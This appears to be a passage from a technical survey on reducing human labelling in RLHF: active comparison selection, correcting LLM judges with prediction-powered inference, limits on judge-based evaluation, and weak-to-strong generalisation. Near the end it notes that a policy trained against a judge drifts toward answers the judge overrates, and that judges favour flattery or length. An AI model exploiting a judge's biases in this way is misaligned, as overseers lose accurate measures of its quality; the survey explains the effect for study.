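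With rewards of at most 1 and a KL penalty of β = 0.1, the chance of drawing A falls below 1 in 22,000. Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, the policy loses at least 0.5 on the KL-regularised objective in each of the roughly 11,000 rounds after the first. So the exponential growth comes from the method itself, not just from a weakness in the analysis.

Both papers solve the problem by letting the opponent improve. Chen and colleagues divide training into intervals. In each one, the current policy gives one answer and a fixed opponent gives the other, and the method explores answers that might have a high win rate against this opponent. The newly trained policy then becomes the opponent for the next interval.

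Comparing answers with those of a strong opponent keeps the differences in reward small enough to estimate from votes. Let R be the largest possible reward difference. Chen and colleagues prove that if the policy's answer is at most one unit better than the opponent's, the reward gap between the best answer and the policy's is at most 20R times the gap between their win rates against the opponent. The usual conversion from win rates to rewards has a factor of about e^R instead. At R = 10, the factor falls from about 22,000 to 200. The new factor is smaller only when R is above about 4.5. With this method, the number of labels needed grows polynomially with R.

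Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy. Over T rounds, the total regret grows as T^((β+1)/(β+2)) and depends only polynomially on the range of rewards and the number of answers. The growth rate is the usual √T when β = 0 but rises to T^(2/3) when β = 1, which means slower learning. They conjecture that some slowdown is unavoidable without exponential factors. Their theorem covers a fixed list of answers without prompts, and its bound grows at least as fast as the square of the list's length, which makes it too large to be useful for free text.

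### Label savings in language models

In early tests on small models, choosing which comparisons to label greatly reduced the number needed. Das and colleagues trained reward models on GPT-2's features to recognise positive film reviews, with labels from a sentiment classifier. Their method was more accurate with 250 chosen comparisons than random selection was with 2,000.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) report a saving of more than tenfold for a much larger model. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 answers. A set of 100 small networks attached to the reward model then predicts the outcome of every possible comparison, and the algorithm selects the pair for which these predictions vary most.

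This rule distinguishes ignorance from noise in the labels. If all 100 networks predict a 50% chance of winning, they rate the answers as equally good, and the variance of their predictions is zero. If half predict 90% and half 10%, the average is still 50%, but one label would provide 0.53 bits of information about which half is right. In one example, the task was to classify a comment as positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

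With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched the win rate that ordinary offline RLHF reached with 200,000. That factor of ten measures the combined effect of training online and choosing which answers to compare. The offline baseline collected all its comparisons from the initial model, while the new method updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. The new method also added a small positive constant to each training signal, without which online training eventually collapsed. Asghari and colleagues also tested an online version that picked two of the 16 answers at random, and it performed worse than the version that chose the pair.

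The predicted 1,000-fold saving at a million labels comes from extrapolating two fitted curves. One is extended to five times the largest dataset tested, and the other, for offline RLHF, to 5,000 times that size. A small error in the fitted exponents could greatly change the predicted saving.

A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback stood in for human raters, choosing between answers according to the Bradley–Terry model. The same reward model judged the final policies. Unlike the reward model, people get tired and overlook subtle differences, so their labels on the selected pairs might be less informative.

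A study with a fairer baseline found almost no benefit from active selection. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared active and random selection in online direct preference optimisation, with the same number of labels and the same training for both. The experiments used models with up to 7 billion parameters, tasks in harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions, and labels from reward models or GPT-5 models. With Qwen3-1.7B as the policy and a strong reward model as the judge, models trained with either method won about 50–60% of comparisons against the starting model, with no significant difference between the methods. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, active selection did worse than random. Active selection also made each round of labelling and training take about 20 times as long.

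Oh and colleagues suggest that a well-pre-trained policy's answers are already varied and relevant enough for random pairs to provide sufficient training data. Their selection rule may also partly explain the result. It first picks the prompts on which the policy's answers are least predictable, then the pairs with the largest estimated difference in reward. Zhao and Jun's rule gives such pairs a low priority, because it is usually already clear which answer is better. Labelling one of these pairs is informative mainly when the model is confidently wrong. The result is therefore stronger evidence against Oh and colleagues' rule than against measuring uncertainty with a set of networks, which they did not test.

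Active selection made training more stable for Gemma-2B, a weaker model, on the harmlessness task. With random selection and a safety reward model as the judge, some training runs collapsed, and accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.55 points on average (standard deviation 15.90). With active selection, accuracy rose by 0.06 points (standard deviation 0.36). The difference was much smaller for Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B, and active selection did not meaningfully improve win rate for any of the three models.

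## Using model judgements and automatic checks alongside human labels

A developer can reduce the number of human labels needed by using language models and automatic checks to judge some outputs. A language model can compare two answers for far less than a person would charge, and a computer can run unit tests on thousands of programs overnight. However, model judges have systematic biases, so the developer still needs some human labels to measure and correct those biases.

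### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

Suppose a developer wants to know how often people prefer a new assistant's answers to the old one's. People have compared 500 random pairs of answers. A model judge has compared the same 500 pairs and 10,000 others. The judge picks the new assistant in 62% of the 10,000 pairs. On the 500 shared pairs, the judge picks the new assistant 60% of the time, while people pick it 52% of the time. The judge therefore seems to overstate the new assistant's win rate by 8 points, and the corrected estimate is 62 − 8 = 54%.

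Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give this method its current name, though survey statisticians have long used the same formula as the "difference estimator". Let Y be 1 if a person prefers the new answer and 0 otherwise, and let J be the judge's verdict on the same scale. With n human labels and N further pairs,

estimate = (average of J over the N pairs) − (average of J − Y over the n pairs).

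The judge's average cancels in expectation, which leaves the average human verdict, however biased the judge is. The two averages come from different pairs, so their variances add up:

variance = Var(J)/N + Var(J − Y)/n.

The first term is small when N is large. The judge then improves the estimate only if the second term is smaller than Var(Y)/n, the variance from using the human labels alone. If both sets of verdicts split evenly, Var(Y) is 0.25 and Var(J − Y) is the share of pairs on which the judge and people disagree. A judge that disagrees with people on 35% of pairs therefore makes the estimate less precise than using no judge.

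*PPI++* (2023) avoids this loss by giving the judge a weight λ:

estimate = (average of Y over the n pairs) + λ·(average of J over the N pairs − average of J over the n pairs).

With λ = 0 the developer ignores the judge, and λ = 1 gives the original formula. The variance is now

Var(Y)/n − 2λ·Cov(J, Y)/n + λ²·Var(J)·(1/n + 1/N).

This is a quadratic in λ. At its minimum, with ρ for the correlation between J and Y, it equals

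(Var(Y)/n)·(1 − ρ²·N/(N + n)).

The n labels are then worth as much as n/(1 − ρ²·N/(N + n)) labels without a judge. The table gives this effective number for the example with 500 human labels. If both sets of verdicts split evenly, the correlation ρ is 2a − 1, where a is the rate of agreement.

| Agreement between judge and people | Correlation ρ | Effective labels with 10,000 judged pairs | Effective labels with unlimited judged pairs |
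|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.3 | 547 | 549 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 656 | 667 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 938 | 980 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1,280 | 1,389 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 2,188 | 2,632 |

At 85% agreement, the 95% margin of error shrinks from 4.4 percentage points to 3.2. As the last column shows, judging more pairs soon stops helping, because the remaining error comes from estimating the judge's bias, and only more human labels can reduce that error.

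Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, rearranges the formula to plan a study. If a study would need n* human ratings without a judge, it needs at least n*·(1 − ρ²) with one. For n* = 200 and ρ² = 0.7, that minimum is 60, and a study with 2,000 judged items needs 65. Sending more human reviews to the topics where the judge is unreliable helps only a little. In Kim's example, where ρ² is 0.8 on half of the items and 0.3 on the other half, the best split needs 94 human ratings and an even split needs about 101.

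Noise in the human labels also limits how much a judge can reduce the number of labels needed, because the goal is to estimate how people would vote and no judge can predict a rater's random mistakes. Suppose raters are right 73% of the time and a judge always knows the better answer. The two agree on only 73% of pairs, so ρ is 0.46, and using the judge is equivalent to having at most 27% more human labels. If raters favour flattery, the corrected estimate will also include that bias.

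### When there are too few labels to trust the judge

The developer has to estimate the best λ from the same scarce human labels. *PPI++* promises an estimate that is never worse than the one from human labels alone, but Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this holds only when n is large. For normally distributed scores and unlimited judged cases, the correlation must exceed

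1/√(n − 2)

before the judge helps. That is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.10 for 102. Below the threshold, the error in λ costs more than the judge contributes.

Choosing λ and calculating the margin of error from the same labels also tends to make the margin too narrow. Mani and colleagues analyse a version that splits the labels in half, chooses λ on one half, applies it to the other, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. This removes the bias but raises the threshold to 0.35 for 20 labels.

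The judge must also not have been trained on the human labels used to correct it. If it had memorised the 500 human labels, it would show no bias on those pairs, and the correction would be zero even if the judge were badly wrong on other pairs.

### Why a judge rarely more than doubles the labels

Developers most want help evaluating new models, which may be better than any available judge. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that in this situation a judge can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

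Let b be the share of the new model's answers that are correct, and let a be the share of answers on which the judge's pass-or-fail verdict matches the truth. On yes-or-no questions, a is simply the judge's own accuracy. The theorem assumes

0.5 ≤ a ≤ b,

so the judge is no better at marking the answers than the model is at giving them. Then ρ² is at most 0.5, and the factor 1/(1 − ρ²) is at most 2. Dorner and colleagues also prove that no other unbiased method using the same random samples of pass-or-fail verdicts can have a lower variance than the estimator with the best λ.

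The limit arises because the judge's false alarms make it harder to estimate how many mistakes the model makes. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge grades 90% of those answers correctly. Out of 100 answers, the judge then makes 10 errors, as many as the model. In the best case, it catches all 10 of the model's mistakes, and its own errors all consist of failing correct answers. It therefore fails 20 answers, of which half are really wrong. The squared correlation between the judge's grades and the correct grades is 0.44, so each human label counts for about 1.8 labels used without the judge.

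The general proof replaces each verdict with the probability c that the answer is correct given that verdict. Here c is 1 for answers that pass and 0.5 for those that fail. This step cannot lower the squared correlation. The average squared error of these probabilities is the average of c(1 − c), and Dorner and colleagues show that it is at least (1 − b)/2 whenever the judge meets the condition. Dividing by the variance of the true score, b(1 − b), gives

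ρ² ≤ 1 − 1/(2b),

so the factor is at most 2b. It approaches 2 only for a nearly perfect model. If the judge makes only a fraction ε of the model's number of errors, the limit rises to 2/ε. A judge with half as many errors could at best quadruple the value of the labels.

High agreement does not guarantee any saving. A judge that passes 90% of the answers at random would match the truth 82% of the time in this example, with a correlation of zero. Without correction, a judge's scores can even rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge answers 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and two models answer all of those and some others correctly, for accuracies of 85% and 95%. If the judge marks them against its own answers, the first scores 95% and the second 85%, because every question that a model gets right and the judge gets wrong counts as a mistake.

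In experiments with models from 2023 and 2024, Dorner and colleagues found that the factor stayed below 2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 judged chatbot answers on MT-Bench, the factor approached 2 for some models but never reached it. Letting the judge report a probability instead of a verdict raised the factor, and with Llama 3.1 405B as the judge it slightly exceeded 2 for a model whose accuracy was 5% lower. Those judges are obsolete, but the theorem depends on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates, so the limit can still apply to a better judge if the models it evaluates have also improved.

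### Ways round the limit

The condition fails when marking is much easier than answering. Checking a Sudoku solution takes less skill than finding one, so a weak judge can mark a strong solver with few errors. Dorner and colleagues also mention specialised judges with plenty of training data as another exception. They tested whether splitting MMLU into its 57 subjects would help, since a judge that is weaker overall might be stronger in some subjects. When GPT-4 judged stronger models, the factor stayed below 2 in every subject.

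The theorem assumes that the developer must learn the judge's error rates from the labels, so knowing them in advance would change the problem. Suppose a judge is known to pass 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. If it passes 74% of a new model's answers, then 80% of the model's answers must be good, because 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. The developer needs no new human labels to calculate this. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate.

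The judge's error rates may change from one model to the next. For example, a judge might catch an old model's obvious errors but miss a new model's plausible ones. Estimating the rates again requires new human labels, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that its corrected estimate then has lower variance than an estimate from human labels alone only for some combinations of the judge's error rates and the model's true score.

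### Correcting the labels used for training

The same correction works on a training loss, since a loss is an average over cases. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply it to direct preference optimisation. They calculate the loss on many AI-labelled comparisons, then subtract an estimate of the bias. To estimate the bias, they take the human-labelled comparisons and subtract the average loss with the human labels from the average loss with the AI labels. If different models wrote the answers in the two datasets, the method reweights the human-labelled comparisons much as Ackermann and colleagues did for a changing policy, and the weights for long texts can become just as extreme.

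Let m be the log-odds that the policy being trained implies for the first answer. The correction is zero where the human and the AI agree. Where they disagree, it adds m to the loss if the human preferred the second answer and subtracts m if the human preferred the first. Unlike the ordinary logistic loss, this term has no lower limit. A network that could fit each disagreement separately would keep reducing the loss by becoming more certain about them, so training has to stop early or restrict the network in some other way.

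In experiments on sentiment, summaries and single-turn dialogue, Xia and colleagues report results close to those of a model trained entirely on human labels. *DeDPO* (2026), which applies a similar correction to diffusion models, reports results that match or exceed those from training on human labels alone. The factor-two theorem does not rule out these results, because it concerns the estimate of one model's score. Training may also need only a rough estimate of the loss to produce nearly the same policy. Neither result shows that a developer could do without the human labels, since the correction depends entirely on them.

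### Strong students of weak teachers

Some developers train a model on a weaker model's labels without correcting them. In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model and found that it outperformed the weaker model on a variety of tasks, though it did less well than when trained on correct labels. Outperforming the weaker model in this way is called weak-to-strong generalisation. The weaker model was meant to stand in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves.

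Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a condition under which the student must improve on the teacher. They measure every error as an average squared difference. If the student can represent the truth and picks the function closest to the teacher's labels from a convex set, then

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit,

where the misfit is the average squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the student still differs from the teacher by 0.04 after training, the student's error is at most 0.06.

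The proof uses an inequality form of Pythagoras' theorem. The teacher T, the truth F and the student S are points in a space of functions. The set is convex and contains both S and F, so it also contains the line segment between them. Since S is the closest point in the set to T, moving from S towards F cannot reduce the distance to T. The angle at S between the directions to T and F is therefore at least 90 degrees, so the squared distance from T to F is at least the sum of the squared distances from S to T and from S to F.

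For example, suppose a teacher scores answers by accuracy but adds a bonus for length, which is unrelated to accuracy and contributes a squared error of 0.09. A student that can represent accuracy but not length discards the bonus, so the misfit is 0.09 and the student's error is zero. If the student can also represent length, it copies the bonus exactly, and the misfit and the gain are both zero. The student therefore corrects only mistakes that it cannot reproduce, and large language models reproduce a preference for length very easily, as the StackExchange experiment with *WorldPM* showed.

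Convexity holds if training adjusts only the last linear layer, but not if it adjusts the whole network. Without convexity, a student can do worse than its teacher. Suppose the true value is 0, the teacher predicts 0.6, and the student can output only 0 or 1. Training the student to match the teacher makes it output 1, which is closer to 0.6, so its squared error is 1 compared with the teacher's 0.36. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) partly avoids this problem by averaging k strong models, with an extra error term that vanishes as k grows. It also extends the theorem to classification with the logarithmic loss.

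The developer can measure the misfit without any correct labels, but cannot tell from it whether the student can represent the truth. If the teacher spots security holes that the student cannot represent, the misfit measures what the student has lost. Charikar and colleagues add an error term of order √ε to account for this, where ε is the smallest error the student could reach. When the number of teacher labels n is finite, they also add terms that fall only as the fourth root of 1/n, so halving these terms takes 16 times as many labels.

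However, more teacher labels do not always help. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) finds that a larger student beats a smaller teacher only when it trains on a limited amount of the teacher's output. With enough output, the student's loss rises again until it matches the teacher's, because a larger student can represent everything the teacher does, including its mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives upper and lower bounds that depend on the teacher's quality, and also warns against training the student too long.

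A student that outperforms its teacher must draw on something besides the teacher's labels. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) analyses a model in which the task needs an easy, specialised skill and a hard, general one. The teacher can pass on only the easy skill, but the student already has the hard one from pre-training. Too much training on the teacher's labels can make the student forget the hard skill.

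### When a signal adds information

The chain rule of mutual information separates signals that bring something new from those that repeat what people have already said. If Y is the human feedback and A is an additional signal,

I(U; Y, A) = I(U; Y) + I(U; A | Y).

The last term is the information A adds about the target once the human feedback is known. Suppose half of a set of programs do what their users want and half contain a bug. A rater who classifies programs correctly 73% of the time provides 0.16 bits per program. A unit test that fails half of the faulty programs and none of the good ones provides 0.31 bits on its own. If the rater's errors are independent of the test's, the test adds 0.26 bits to the rater's 0.16. The test adds information because it runs the program, while the rater only reads it.

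A reward model that starts from random weights and trains only on the same human labels adds no information to them, by the data-processing inequality, even if it agrees with the raters 95% of the time. It can still be useful as a judge, because it applies what it learned from earlier labels to thousands of new pairs.

For a judge that starts from pre-trained weights W, the inequality gives

I(U; A | Y) ≤ I(U; W | Y).

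This can be well above zero, since pre-training text is itself evidence about what people want.

An automatic check adds information only about the part of the target it tests. A proof checker can establish that a proof is valid, but not that it proves the theorem the user had in mind. The guarantees for models trained on checkable answers have the same limitation.

### Errors that judge and model share

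A judge is of little use if it makes the same mistakes as the model it grades. In the earlier example, the model and the judge each answer 90% of questions correctly, and the judge passes any answer that matches its own. If both give the same wrong answers, the judge passes all of the model's mistakes.

| Share of the model's mistakes that the judge also makes | Answers the judge fails | Value of each human label |
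|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1.8 |
| Half | 10% | 1.25 |
| All | 0% | 1 |

The judge is equally accurate in every row, but in the last row it passes everything, so the developer learns nothing from it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) gives a related explanation for weak-to-strong gains, which is that a student with 60% accuracy and a teacher with 70% can produce a student with 75% if their knowledge is complementary.

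Using several judges removes only the errors they do not share. Suppose each judge is wrong on 20% of cases, including 10% that all of them get wrong. If their other errors are independent, the majority verdict of many judges is still wrong 10% of the time. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges from four model families and found style bias in all of them, with scores from 0.10 to 0.76. Position bias was at most 0.04. Length bias varied more in its direction: three judges preferred longer answers, Claude preferred concise ones and GPT-4o was close to neutral. A mixed panel would therefore cancel some of the length bias but little of the style bias.

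As with a reward model, training a policy against a judge moves it towards answers the judge overrates. The judge's bias on this month's answers may therefore be far larger than the bias measured on last month's. Correcting for this bias requires human labels on the current policy's answers, so a developer who needs 500 labels to evaluate one version needs 10,000 to evaluate twenty versions equally well.
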